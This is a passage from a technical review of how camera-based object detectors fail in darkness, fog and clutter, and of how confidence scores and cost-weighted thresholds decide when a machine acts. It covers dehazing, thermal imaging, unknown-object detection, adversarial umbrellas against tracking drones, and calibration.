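Test scores can also hide misses. *ShadowWolf* (2025) describes a detector for wolves in camera-trap photographs that unexpectedly scored worse on daytime images than overall. The camera's infrared lamp reaches only 15 metres, so at night people could label only nearby wolves, which are easier to detect. By day they also labelled distant wolves, and the detector missed many of these. A wolf 40 metres away in the dark would not be counted as a miss, because nobody could see it to label it.

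Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that a drone can measure ambient light directly and warn its crew when there is too little for the detector, which costs almost nothing. Someone would first have to measure the light level below which the detector misses too many objects. The warning would not help in clutter, where the detector can miss objects even in good light.

### Drones in fog

Failures in fog are noisier. Levy Birkental and colleagues trained a YOLOv5 model to detect drones in ordinary video and tested it at ten strengths of artificial fog. They then trained a second model on equal parts clear and foggy images.

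| Fog coefficient | Clear-trained: recall | Clear-trained: precision | Fog-trained: recall | Fog-trained: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 91.9% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| 0.05 | 74.5% | 86.6% | 86.2% | 94.2% |
| 0.07 | 38.2% | 72.7% | 81.6% | 92.6% |
| 0.09 | 18.7% | 32.0% | 76.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.14 | 1.0% | 8.5% | 25.1% | 51.7% |

In the thickest fog, the model trained on clear images missed 99% of the drones, and more than 90% of its detections were false. An operator would have some chance of noticing that something was wrong. These figures may overstate the model's performance, because YOLOv5's standard scoring script picks a new threshold for each test condition, which a deployed system could not do.

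More than a third of the total loss in mean average precision came at the mildest fog level, and the authors conclude that reliability disappears within a narrow range of light to moderate fog. But the mildest fog is denser than "light" suggests. By their formula, in a frame 1,920 pixels wide, it transmits about 11% of the contrast at the centre of the image, where most of the drones are. The thickest fog transmits about 0.2%. An ordinary image has 256 levels of brightness, so in the thickest fog even a black drone would differ from a white sky by about half a level, and rounding would erase much of that difference. No detector could be expected to find it. The sharp early decline is real, but the results in the thickest fog mostly reflect how the fog was generated.

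In tests by Levy Birkental and colleagues, the model trained on clear images lost 96 to 98% of its score between clear air and the thickest fog, in every drone size group. They had expected the largest loss for small drones. They consider the result inconclusive, partly because they shrank the frames to 640 pixels before detection.

### Brightening or dehazing the image first

The obvious remedy is to repair the image before the detector receives it. *WTEFNet* (2025) distinguishes this approach from training the enhancement and the detector together, and from changing how the detector learns. Repairing the image first takes the least work because the detector stays as it is. Eje and colleagues tried it with SCI, a very small network that estimates the lighting in a scene and divides the image by it. The scores below are mean average precision before and after brightening.

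| Detector | Dusk | Night | Severe darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 0.861 → 0.722 | 0.612 → 0.679 | 0.324 → 0.387 |
| YOLOv12n | 0.867 → 0.706 | 0.570 → 0.601 | 0.305 → 0.368 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.855 → 0.713 | 0.590 → 0.582 | 0.268 → 0.282 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.755 → 0.523 | 0.548 → 0.442 | 0.215 → 0.208 |

Brightening the images made every detector worse at dusk, by 16 to 31%. In deeper darkness it gave two detectors a modest gain and made Faster R-CNN worse still. The likely reason is that brightening amplifies noise and distorts colours, so the images look better to a person but still differ from the daylight images used to train the detector. *AMIEOD* (2026) describes this difference as inevitable when using a ready-made enhancer with a detector trained on well-lit images.

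Eje and colleagues then added a rule that leaves bright frames unchanged, brightens dim ones moderately, and removes noise from very dark ones before brightening them strongly. This cut the loss at dusk to between 0.014 and 0.068. The rule should reduce accuracy only slightly in daylight, since it is meant to skip bright frames, but Eje and colleagues did not measure how brightening affects clear images. In severe darkness, three of the four detectors did worse with the rule than with no treatment. The strongest treatment also slowed YOLOv8n from about 26 frames a second to 14.

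In *From Fog to Failure*, Kumar and Chadha (2025) test a system in which a small detector picks out promising regions, a dehazing network clears them, and a larger detector processes the result. Adding the first two steps to a YOLOv5 model raised its mean average precision in fog from 0.485 to 0.615 but lowered it in clear images from 0.564 to 0.490. They suspect that the dehazing network, which they trained mainly on foggy images, distorts images that have no fog. Dehazing did not always lower accuracy in clear images, despite what the paper's title suggests. Applying a simpler dehazing network, AOD-Net, to the whole image raised the same detector's score to 0.582 in fog and 0.681 in clear images. Kumar and Chadha don't explain why dehazing a clear image should help so much, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

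The choice of dehazing method matters less if the detector is trained on dehazed images. In a comparison in *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review of methods for aerial images, detection accuracy varied noticeably between dehazing methods for detectors trained on clear images, but much less for detectors trained on dehazed ones. Retraining, however, removes the main advantage of dehazing images before detection, which is that the detector does not have to change.

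Most of these tests use artificial darkness or fog, because it is hard to photograph the same moving scene twice. For *DarkDriving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an automated car follow the same path on a closed test track by day and by night. They matched the camera positions to within 5 centimetres and produced 9,538 pairs of images. The pairs include real street lamps and headlights, which artificial darkening leaves out. They are still easier than images from a public road at night, because the car drove at about 9 miles an hour to avoid motion blur, the background cars stood still, and the labels cover only cars.

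### Training on dark or foggy images

Retraining the detector on degraded images produces the largest gains in these studies, at least when the test images resemble the training images. In the fog study, the fog-trained model found 76% of the drones at a coefficient of 0.09, while the clear-trained model found 19%. In clear air, fog training lowered recall by about two points and mean average precision by 9%, from 0.567 to 0.515. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nguyen Anh Minh Mai and colleagues in which similar training lowered the performance of a combined lidar and camera system by about 8% in clear conditions.

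The gain is probably close to a best case, because the training and test images were made with the same fog formula at the same ten strengths. Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran a harder test, retraining their detectors on SARD images darkened to the two milder levels and testing them on the darkest. Recall rose from zero to 19% for YOLOv11, 12% for Faster R-CNN and 6% for RT-DETR. So the darkest images still held some usable information, and the original failure was partly due to the training. But even YOLOv11 still missed about four in five people, which is too many for a successful search.

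The side effects differed between detectors. Averaged over the 24 degraded conditions other than low light, recall rose by 3.7 points for Faster R-CNN but fell by 1.9 for YOLOv11 and 4.3 for RT-DETR. RT-DETR also lost 3 points on clean images. Nobody has explained this pattern, and some of it could be chance because each detector was retrained only once.

On the 300 real night images, the retrained YOLOv11 found 4 of 759 people, up from 2. Training on artificial darkness improved detection in artificial darkness but barely helped on these real images, and it seems wise to assume the same of artificial fog until someone shows otherwise. Training on real night images would presumably help more, but people would have to collect and label them, and the labelers would have to find the targets in the dark images themselves.

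### Raw sensor data and thermal images

Before a detector receives an image, the camera's built-in software normally removes noise, adjusts colours and compresses 12 or 14 bits per pixel to 8, with settings chosen to please human viewers. Some of the lost detail could matter in the dark. For example, surfaces at 0.9% and 1.0% of full brightness are about four steps apart in a 12-bit raw image, but only one or two apart in a typical 8-bit image. If noise is already as large as four steps, the finer scale helps only when the detector can average over many pixels.

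Using raw data could therefore improve detection, but it is unclear by how much. AegisBench and the fog study both degrade finished images, so they don't measure this gain or any loss of performance in clear conditions. Raw data would also be harder to use, because formats vary between sensors and most labelled collections contain finished images. A detector trained on finished images would need retraining.

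Thermal images contain information that a dark visible image lacks, so adding them is much more likely than brightening to help a detector find people at night. A designer can feed the thermal image to the network as an extra colour channel, combine features from two networks, or run two detectors separately and merge their boxes. The first two methods need the images to line up. If two cameras with lenses 10 centimetres apart and 32 pixels per degree were aligned for objects at 50 metres, a pedestrian at 5 metres would be offset by about 33 pixels between the two images. A network that relies on matching outlines could then do worse than a detector using one camera, even on a clear day.

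Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend thermal cameras for night searches but did not test them. Levy Birkental and colleagues left out the thermal half of their drone videos, but they describe CST Anti-UAV, a 2025 thermal benchmark in which very small drones fly over busy cities. The best tracking program scored 36% on it, compared with 68% on an older thermal benchmark with simpler scenes and far fewer tiny drones. Small targets and cluttered backgrounds therefore remain difficult even in thermal images.

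### Vision-language models

A vision-language model combines an image network with a language model to answer questions about a picture. Such models train on far more varied images than a typical detector, which might make them more tolerant of degraded ones. Yee and colleagues tested this on SynDORBench's rendered scenes with 16 open vision-language models and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, using the detector YOLO11x for comparison. They asked the vision-language models to reply with 1 or 0 to whether a person was visible.

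By day, YOLO11x answered correctly for 95% of images at 5.4 metres and 53% at 23 metres. Google's Gemma 3n E4B, one of the best vision-language models, scored at least 99% at every distance. At night, average accuracy across the distances fell to 55% for YOLO11x and 79% for Gemma 3n E4B. Yee and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are substantially more robust than conventional detectors.

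The scores don't fully support this. Every scene contains one rendered person. A night image is labelled "no person" only if a program fitted to human judgements rated that person as impossible to make out, and the daytime images are apparently all labelled "person". A model that always answered "person" would therefore get a perfect daytime score. Gemma 3 4B seems to have come close to doing this at night. At 5.4 metres, it was right 92.7% of the time, but its macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "person" and "no person", was only 51%. About 92% of those images seem to be labelled "person", so always answering "person" would give an accuracy of about 92% and a macro-F1 of about 48%. Averaged over the distances, no model's macro-F1 at night exceeded 71%.

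Processing the dark images to imitate a night-vision camera helped some models and hurt others. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 64% to 76%, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL 7B fell from 79% to 75%. YOLO11x gained two points.

Yee and colleagues limited the open models to 8 billion parameters for speed, and GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026. The benchmark also has no images of an empty field at night. Such images would be the crucial test for a trap or a car, because a model that finds people in the dark by reporting them everywhere would keep triggering the machine when no one is there. Even a correct answer of 1 would not be enough for braking or aiming, because it gives no location.

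## False alarms and wrong classes

A network may wrongly mark a box "pedestrian" because the box covers a noisy patch of hedge, a kind of object the network never learned, or a signpost that looks like a pedestrian from 80 metres away. These errors look the same in the log, but a fix for one often doesn't prevent the others.

### Background that resembles a target

Detectors raise false alarms on empty scenes partly because each image gives them so many chances to make an error. A typical YOLO model covers a 640-by-640-pixel image with grids of 8-, 16- and 32-pixel cells, 8,400 cells in all, and scores every one. If each cell had a one-in-100,000 chance of passing the threshold by accident, about 8% of empty images would contain a false alarm, or nearly one a second at ten images a second. The error rate here is invented, and neighbouring cells don't err independently, but the example shows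 how a tiny error rate per cell adds up.

Clutter, unlike random noise, can trigger the same false alarm in frame after frame. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) reports that detectors tested on crop plants gave weak target scores to leaf edges and the green cups beneath flowers. A high threshold rejects such weak detections, but an operator who lowers it to recover missed targets also accepts them as false alarms. Taylor and colleagues found that limiting misses to 20% resulted in 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image in real photographs of fog, rain, snow and blowing sand. The rate was far higher at night, though those images came from a different collection.

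The cleanest way to measure false alarms is to run the detector on images without any targets. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) did this with two small YOLO models. At a threshold of 0.25, they raised an alarm on 2.4% and 2.9% of the images that held neither fire nor smoke. With the threshold set low enough to miss only 1% of the images with fire or smoke, the false alarm rate rose to between 6.7% and 21.9%, depending on the model and the rule for combining boxes. One model's highest-scoring false alarms included clouds over mountains, a warm wall lamp in a bedroom and a forest in fog, so fog can cause false alarms as well as hide targets.

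At a false alarm rate of 2.4%, a camera that checks one image a minute would raise about 35 false alarms a day. A real camera might raise fewer, because many of the empty test images show scenes that people could mistake for fire. It might also raise more if it is used in a new location. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) set thresholds for 0.5 and 1 false alarm per frame at one location and kept them at others. No detector working alone stayed within its limit at the new locations.

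Some false alarms may also be correct detections of objects that nobody labelled. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) rechecked 500 or 600 images from each of four standard collections and found real objects missing from the original labels. Sandireddy was similarly unsure whether small spots near the horizon in hillside images were distant smoke.

Training on some images that contain no targets can reduce false alarms. In *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025), two detectors of river litter made fewer false detections when 20% of the training images showed only background. With a larger share, they missed more litter and precision hardly improved.

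### Objects outside the list of classes

A detector trained on twenty classes can only label an object as one of those twenty or fail to detect it. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows a giraffe that such a detector labelled a horse with a confidence score of 0.96.

The arithmetic behind the score helps explain this. Many detectors, including Faster R-CNN, convert raw class scores into confidence scores with the softmax function:

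pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + ... + exp(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the raw score for class i, and background counts as one of the n classes. If a box has raw scores of 5 for horse, 2 for cow and 1 for background, its confidence score for horse is about 0.94. An animal that fits every class less well might have raw scores of 3, 0 and −1, but its confidence score for horse would be the same, because only the differences between raw scores matter. A high confidence score therefore means that "horse" fits better than the other classes, even if none of them fits well. Recent YOLO models score each class separately, so they can give a giraffe a low score for every class, but its legs and mane may still produce a high score for horse.

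The detector may also ignore the unknown object, because training penalises it for drawing boxes around the many unlabelled things in its training images. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, tested a detector trained only on ordinary street classes. It found just 25.5% of the unfamiliar obstacles in one set of road images, even when a box with any label counted as a detection.

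*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors more often located unknown objects that resembled known classes, as a fox resembles a dog, but also misclassified them more often. The detectors mostly ignored less similar objects.

### Flagging unknown objects

A system can abstain, leaving objects it doesn't recognise unnamed. The simplest rule is to reject boxes with low confidence scores, but the giraffe would pass. Lee and colleagues instead compare features inside the box with the averages for each known class. They take these features from before the layers used only to find and name known classes, since those layers needn't preserve what distinguishes a giraffe from a horse. Their method then ranks the box among known objects of similar size, treating boxes that touch the edge of the image separately. The giraffe ranked at 0.002, meaning that almost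 no known object was as unusual, while a real horse ranked at 0.92.

The table shows the share of boxes on unknown objects that each rule flagged when it was set to reject 5% of boxes on known objects. VOC contains everyday photographs, and BDD100K contains driving images.

| Detector trained on | Source of unknown objects | Low confidence score | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | COCO | 28% | 56% |
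| VOC | OpenImages | 25% | 71% |
| BDD100K | COCO | 19% | 76% |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 21% | 86% |

Rejecting 5% of real targets may be acceptable for a cat trap, because the cat may come back. In a car, it means discarding one in twenty of the pedestrians the detector found. Some kinds of boxes can also be rejected more often than others. With a single cut-off for all boxes, the share of known objects rejected reached 20% in one group of VOC boxes and 37% in one group from BDD100K. Small boxes and boxes at the image edge were worst affected, which matters for distant pedestrians because their boxes are small. Ranking by size and edge contact reduced the worst figure to 7.5%.

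The 5% limit also depends on new images resembling the reference images. Darkness and fog change the features of familiar objects too, so a check set in daylight could reject many real pedestrians at night. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images removed most false alarms, but by rejecting real pedestrians it also raised misses about fourteenfold.

Montoya and colleagues object to the benchmark behind figures like those in the table. It counts only objects that received a box, which makes the results look better than they are. In one combination, a detector drew no box on 59% of the images. The supposedly unknown images also contained some people and dining tables, which were known classes, and the benchmark penalized methods that correctly accepted them. When Montoya and colleagues scored earlier methods against labelled objects, the methods correctly identified only about 14% of the unknowns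 most similar to known classes and 3 to 9% of the least similar. The detectors used for the least similar group were trained on driving images, which may explain part of that gap.

To detect the ignored objects, Ilyas and colleagues added an "unknown" class. They used an image generator to insert out-of-place objects into street scenes, then trained a detector to find them along with cars and pedestrians.

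| Road images | Unknown objects found, ordinary training | Found with "unknown" class | Correct / false "unknown" boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 25.5% | 85.2% | 474 / 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 60.9% | 57.3% | 419 / 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | 28.7% | 64.6% | 1,245 / 2,565 |

Adding the new class lowered mean average precision on known objects only slightly, from 42.2% to 40.6%. But between half and three-quarters of the "unknown" boxes were false, which would be far too many for a car that brakes hard at each one. The lower score on RoadAnomaly is misleading because the ordinary detector reached 60.9% only by drawing 6,772 false boxes.

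Another approach, *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026), uses a second model to check the detector's labels. The second model, Meta's SAM 3, finds objects that match a written prompt. If the detector labels an elephant "cow", SAM 3 searches for a cow, finds none there, and the system flags the box. The method beat earlier ones that also needed no extra training, but its test images never contain known and unknown objects together. If an elephant overlaps a real cow, the system might not flag the wrong label.

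A second model that checks the detections has to work from the same poor image. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, false detections per frame fell from 0.86 to 0.64 for one detector and from 1.63 to 1.15 for another when a larger model rechecked the boxes. But the results varied widely between locations, and false detections rose at some, so the paper does not claim that rechecking reduces them.

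After detecting an object, the machine must still choose whether to act. A trap can safely do nothing when it doesn't recognise an animal, but a car that doesn't react to an unknown object in its lane may hit it.

### Look-alikes

Adding a class for giraffes would probably fix the giraffe error, but it would not help when the image lacks the details that separate two classes. Johnson's observers needed about four times as many line pairs to recognise an object's class as to detect it. In clear air, an object they could just recognise at 100 metres would still be detectable at 400. Between those distances, an observer could see that something is there but not reliably tell what it is. Most detectors have no output for an object of unknown class.

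Suppose a zebra has stripes 5 centimetres wide and the camera has 32 pixels per degree. Beyond about 90 metres, each pixel covers more than one stripe, and black and white merge into grey. The zebra is still more than 40 pixels long at that distance, more than enough to detect it, but the image no longer shows the stripes that most clearly distinguish it from a horse. Noise and fog would hide the stripes at shorter distances.

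A check for unknown objects can miss one that looks like a known object. In one of the failures that Lee and colleagues show, a zebra passes their test as a horse even though its stripes are visible. An automatic trap that mistakes a Tasmanian devil for a cat makes the same type of error, as does a security camera system that mistakes a snack bag for a gun.

More pixels, a closer view or a longer wait can supply the missing detail. Otherwise, a designer can merge classes when the difference between them doesn't affect the action, as Taylor and colleagues did when they scored their detector on vehicles, two-wheelers and people.

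### Learned shortcuts

A network may learn to rely on the background if it predicts the label in the training images. If nearly every training photograph of a boat includes water, the water helps the network identify boats, and nothing in training discourages it from using that cue. The problem becomes apparent only when a boat is on a trailer or another object is on the water.

The best-known example is probably fiction. In the usual version, an army trained a network to find tanks, but all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network learned to recognize the weather. The details vary, and the writer Gwern Branwen, who traced many versions, found no original experiment and concluded that the story probably never happened. Classifiers can make this kind of mistake, however. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin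 deliberately trained a classifier on wolves in snow and huskies without snow, and it then labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

Shortcuts can also inflate the scores of methods that flag unknown objects, because the known and unknown objects usually come from different photograph collections. Lee and colleagues checked this by placing boxes on empty background and scoring them as if they held objects. A score that depends only on the object should separate the two collections' empty boxes no better than chance, which is 50 on their scale. The result stayed within 6 points of 50 in three of the four combinations, but reached 73.5 for the detector trained on VOC and tested on OpenImages. The style of the photographs therefore probably accounts for some of the 71% in the table for that combination.

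To remove a shortcut, a developer has to break the link it relies on, for example by photographing the target against many backgrounds and the same backgrounds without it. Adding more images of the same kind doesn't do this.

### Deliberate deception

People can cause any of these errors on purpose. A decoy is a deliberately built look-alike, such as an inflatable tank. Camouflage mostly causes misses. A printed pattern can exploit features specific to a network, even though a person may see only an odd picture. Deception needs separate treatment because ordinary error rates don't apply to it. An error that occurs once in a million random images can occur every time if someone knows how to provoke it.

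*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested a patterned umbrella against three commercial drones that follow a chosen person. Such a drone keeps a box around the person in its camera image and adjusts its distance to keep the box the same size. When the box shrank to a small area of the umbrella, the drone moved closer, as if the person had walked away.

Each drone made ten flights. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, which started 12 metres away, came within 9 metres in 60% of flights and within 6 metres in 30%, but never crashed into the umbrella. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir follow from only about 2 metres. The Neo crashed in 60% of flights and the HoverAir in 80%. With so few flights, a measured rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

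The study shows that the weakness exists in products people can buy, but not that any patterned umbrella will work. Only one of the umbrellas worked against the commercial drones, and patterns generally worked poorly against tracking programs they were not designed for. The team's most impressive result, a 100% success rate at close range, was against programs whose workings they knew in full. In that test, they moved the drone by hand for safety and used the same location and person as in their training videos. All these systems were tracking a person someone had already selected, which is a different task from finding a target in a new scene.

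Defences can also raise false alarms. One program that checks whether a tracked person's outline and movements stay consistent raised an alarm in 66% of cases with an ordinary umbrella, but in only 52% with a pattern adapted to avoid such checks.

### A person pushing a bicycle at night

Suppose someone pushes a bicycle across an unlit road and the detector reports nothing. The image may be too dark, or the detector may have found both the person and the bicycle but discarded the boxes because their scores were too low. For example, if the network scored "person" at 0.40 and "bicycle" at 0.42, a threshold of 0.45 would remove both correct detections. If the network drew no box even at very low scores, an engineer could repeat the scene in daylight. If a box then appears, darkness is the likely cause. Otherwise, the training images may have included too few people walking beside bicycles.

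The label "vehicle" at 100 metres is most likely a look-alike error, since the image may show little more than a reflector and a wide, dark outline. If so, the label should change as the car gets closer. If it persists at 15 metres in a sharp image, a shortcut based on position is a more plausible explanation than missing detail, because most objects in the middle of a dark traffic lane in the training images were probably vehicles. Having the same person walk along the verge would test this.

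The label "bicycle" is partly correct for a person pushing a bicycle. A detector with separate classes can draw one box around the person and another around the bicycle, and non-maximum suppression will keep both. If only the bicycle's box remains, the scoring used by Taylor and colleagues would count one two-wheeler detected and one person missed. The label becomes dangerous when software that uses it assumes the bicycle is being ridden along its lane, as happened in the 2018 Uber crash. A cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second covers 10 metres in two seconds, while someone walking covers about 3.

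A check for unknown objects might not help, since people and bicycles are both known classes. A car could instead brake for anything of that size in its path, whatever the label, but it would then also brake for a large cardboard box.

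## Confidence scores and the threshold for acting

Lowering the threshold from 0.45 to 0.35 would have kept the person pushing the bicycle, but probably also a few reflections and bushes. To choose a threshold sensibly, a designer has to know how often boxes with a given score are right and decide how bad each kind of error would be.

### What a score of 0.9 means

If a detector is calibrated, a confidence score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the detection is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors that work outside their training conditions, gives the usual definition of calibration, which is that about 80% of the detections with a score of 0.8 are right.

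A network's design doesn't guarantee that its confidence scores match how often it is right. Training pushes the score towards 1 for labelled objects and towards 0 for everything else. After a large network gets nearly every training image right, further training can keep making its scores more extreme without making it right more often on new images.

*Beyond Classification* (2023) tested detectors on three standard datasets and found them "intrinsically miscalibrated". Calibration also depended on how much a predicted box had to overlap the true one, measured by IoU, to count as correct. On the Pascal VOC photographs, Faster R-CNN and a one-stage detector called FCOS were about equally well calibrated at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but FCOS was much better at 0.75. A score can therefore be a fair estimate of the chance that a pedestrian is there but far too high for the chance that the box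 fits closely.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure for detectors is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), from *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020). An engineer sorts the boxes into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of boxes that are right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of boxes:

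D-ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |s_b − π_b|

Here n_b is the number of boxes in bin b, n the number in all bins, s_b the average score in the bin and π_b its precision. An invented example with 1,000 boxes:

| Scores in the bin | Boxes | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 500 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

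The D-ECE is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.08, but for a machine that acts only on scores above 0.9, the relevant gap is 0.20. The D-ECE also falls if the detector outputs many low-scoring boxes that are almost all wrong. Adding 9,000 boxes with a score of 0.01, of which 1% are right, lowers it to 0.008 without changing the boxes that trigger an action.

Calibration error leaves out missed objects, because they have no score. A detector that finds only one pedestrian in a thousand, and gives that detection a score of 1, therefore has a calibration error of zero. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists the same omission among the drawbacks of related measures that account for the position of the bounding box.

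This matters for the results in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026). Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five detectors only on clear daytime driving images from BDD100K, a large American collection, and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night images from ACDC, another collection. Four of the five are shown here.

| Detector | Calibration error, clear day | Calibration error, night | Loss of mean average precision at night |
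|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.014 | 57.5% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.014 | 53.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.256 | 50.4% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 | 62.9% |

YOLOv8n was slightly better calibrated at night than by day, but its recall for people dropped from 45% to 25%. Its scores were still a good guide to whether its boxes were correct, but it drew far fewer boxes. The very low calibration errors for YOLO may also be partly due to large numbers of low-scoring boxes, as in the invented example.

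DETR's error is so large that its scores would be useless as probabilities, but this is hard to attribute to its transformer design. Mahin and colleagues used nearly the same training settings for every detector, and DETR reached a mean average precision of only 0.28 on clear days, against 0.68 for YOLO11m, so it was probably badly trained. The day and night images also come from different collections, so any difference between them is not due to darkness alone.

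### Correcting the scores

Recalibration converts a detector's scores into more accurate ones without changing the detector. It needs labelled images that were not used in training. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) explains why for a different kind of classifier. If the classifier separates its own training examples perfectly, a correction fitted to those examples turns every score into 0 or 1.

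*Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) divides calibration methods into binning and scaling. The simplest binning method replaces each score with the share of boxes in its bin that were right, so a score of 0.95 in the invented table becomes 0.75. Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data so that a higher score never gets a lower probability. For example, if two groups are the same size, and 60% of the boxes scoring about 0.6 are right but only 50% of those scoring about 0.7 are, the method merges the groups and gives both a probability of 55%.

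Scaling methods change all scores with one formula. Temperature scaling divides the raw score by a number T before the last layer converts it to a confidence score. For a detector that scores each class separately, setting T = 2 takes the square root of the odds. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 0.75. A score of 0.99 becomes about 0.91.

These corrections are least reliable for the highest scores, where the calibration set has few boxes. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns that isotonic regression can assign full confidence to its highest bin. If the 20 highest-scoring boxes in the calibration set all happen to be right, every later box with a score in that range gets a probability of 1. But even with a true error rate of 10%, 20 boxes in a row would all be right about 12% of the time.

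A single correction applied to all boxes also never ranks a lower-scoring box above a higher-scoring one. The designer can use it to set the threshold, but it doesn't change the best available trade-off between misses and false alarms.

### Why scores fitted in daylight mislead at night

Standard recalibration applies one correction to every input on the assumption that new data resemble the old, a weakness that *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes. As an invented example, suppose that by day a detector gives scores near 0.8 to 80 real pedestrians and 20 bushes, so calibration at that score is perfect. At night, half the pedestrians are so faint that their scores drop to 0.3, and headlights on wet leaves raise another 20 bushes to 0.8. A correction fitted by day still leaves 0.8 unchanged, although only 40 of the 80 detections with that score are now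 pedestrians.

Confidence scores can be too high or too low, and the error can differ between classes, object sizes and parts of the image, as *Generalization Under Scrutiny* points out. Taylor and colleagues fitted probabilities to BDD100K images and checked them on real photographs of bad weather. They found the probabilities too low in fog, where 17% of the boxes with a probability near 9% were real objects.

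Refitting the correction for each condition would help, but it requires enough labeled images from that condition. Beemelmanns and colleagues try to avoid this requirement by adjusting the temperature for each box according to how closely its features resemble those of correctly detected objects in the training images. They report better calibration than standard methods in both familiar and changed conditions. But the adjustment applies only to objects for which the detector produced a box.

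The best-known military example of misplaced confidence involves a change of viewpoint. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, about a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" while its own confidence was 90%, and he blamed the training data.

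Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) carried the story in its news roundup of 13 December. The evidence is thin because it consists of one officer's spoken summary, which did not give the number of images or define a correct answer. A 2026 article in Air Force Times attributes the 25% to "real conditions", although Simpson described a new angle, a new sensor and more missiles, and did not mention weather or darkness. The story is a reasonable illustration of how much confidence and accuracy can differ, but it should not be used to estimate how well any current system works.

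### What a miss costs, and what a false alarm costs

Once a score has become a trustworthy probability, the threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost λ, and let p be the probability that the box holds a real target. If the machine acts, it makes an error only when the target is not real, so its expected cost is 1 − p. If it does nothing, its expected cost is λp. Acting is the cheaper choice when

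1 − p ≤ λp, which is the same as p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

Taylor and colleagues take this rule from a 2001 paper by Charles Elkan on decisions with unequal costs.

If a missed pedestrian is nine times as bad as an unnecessary stop, λ is 9 and the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian is at least 10%. Suppose 100 boxes each have a 20% chance of being a pedestrian. Braking for all of them causes 80 unnecessary stops, which is a total harm of 80 if each stop counts as 1. Ignoring them misses 20 pedestrians, which is a total harm of 180. The car should therefore brake for these boxes, even though most of the stops will be unnecessary.

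Suppose the owner of a trap that sprays poison on feral cats considers one dead native animal as bad as 99 cats that get away. Then λ is 1/99 and the threshold is 1/(1 + 1/99), or 0.99. If 100 animals each have a 90% chance of being a feral cat, on average 10 of them are native animals. Counting each dead native animal as one unit of harm, spraying all 100 does 10 units, while letting them all go does 90/99, or about 0.9. The trap therefore shouldn't spray at 90%, although that probability would be more than enough for a car to act.

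A false alarm in a car usually causes a jolt and some annoyance, though a hard stop can cause a rear-end collision. A false alarm in the trap kills an animal that nobody meant to harm. When the action harms whatever it hits and a missed target can be caught another day, λ is small and the threshold has to be close to 1. If missed targets also do great harm, λ rises and the threshold falls. Setting the threshold therefore requires a judgement about values, which no test of the detector can supply.

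Designers who set a threshold without choosing a λ still imply one. They often pick the threshold with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With the detector and probabilities of Taylor and colleagues, this means treating a miss as about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. If SMIRK's scores were calibrated, its threshold of 0.448 would imply a λ of only 1.2 for a missed pedestrian. This low value is partly justified because missing a pedestrian in one image matters little if the next image, a fraction of a second later, shows them clearly.

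The rule must also use the probability that acting is right, which may be lower than the probability that the label is right. Suppose the trap gives an animal a well-calibrated 0.99 probability of being a cat, but one in ten cats that pass the trap is a pet. The probability that the animal is a feral cat is then about 0.89. With λ at 1/99, this trap should never spray based on the image alone, however good its classifier becomes.

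Miscalibration does the most damage where the threshold is high. If only 90% of the animals scoring 0.99 are really feral cats, 100 sprays kill ten other animals instead of the one the owner had accepted. A miscalibrated score can also reverse the decision. At the 0.9 probability from the Air Force test, acting is justified if a miss is at least a ninth as bad as a false alarm. At the actual probability of 0.25, a miss must be at least three times as bad.

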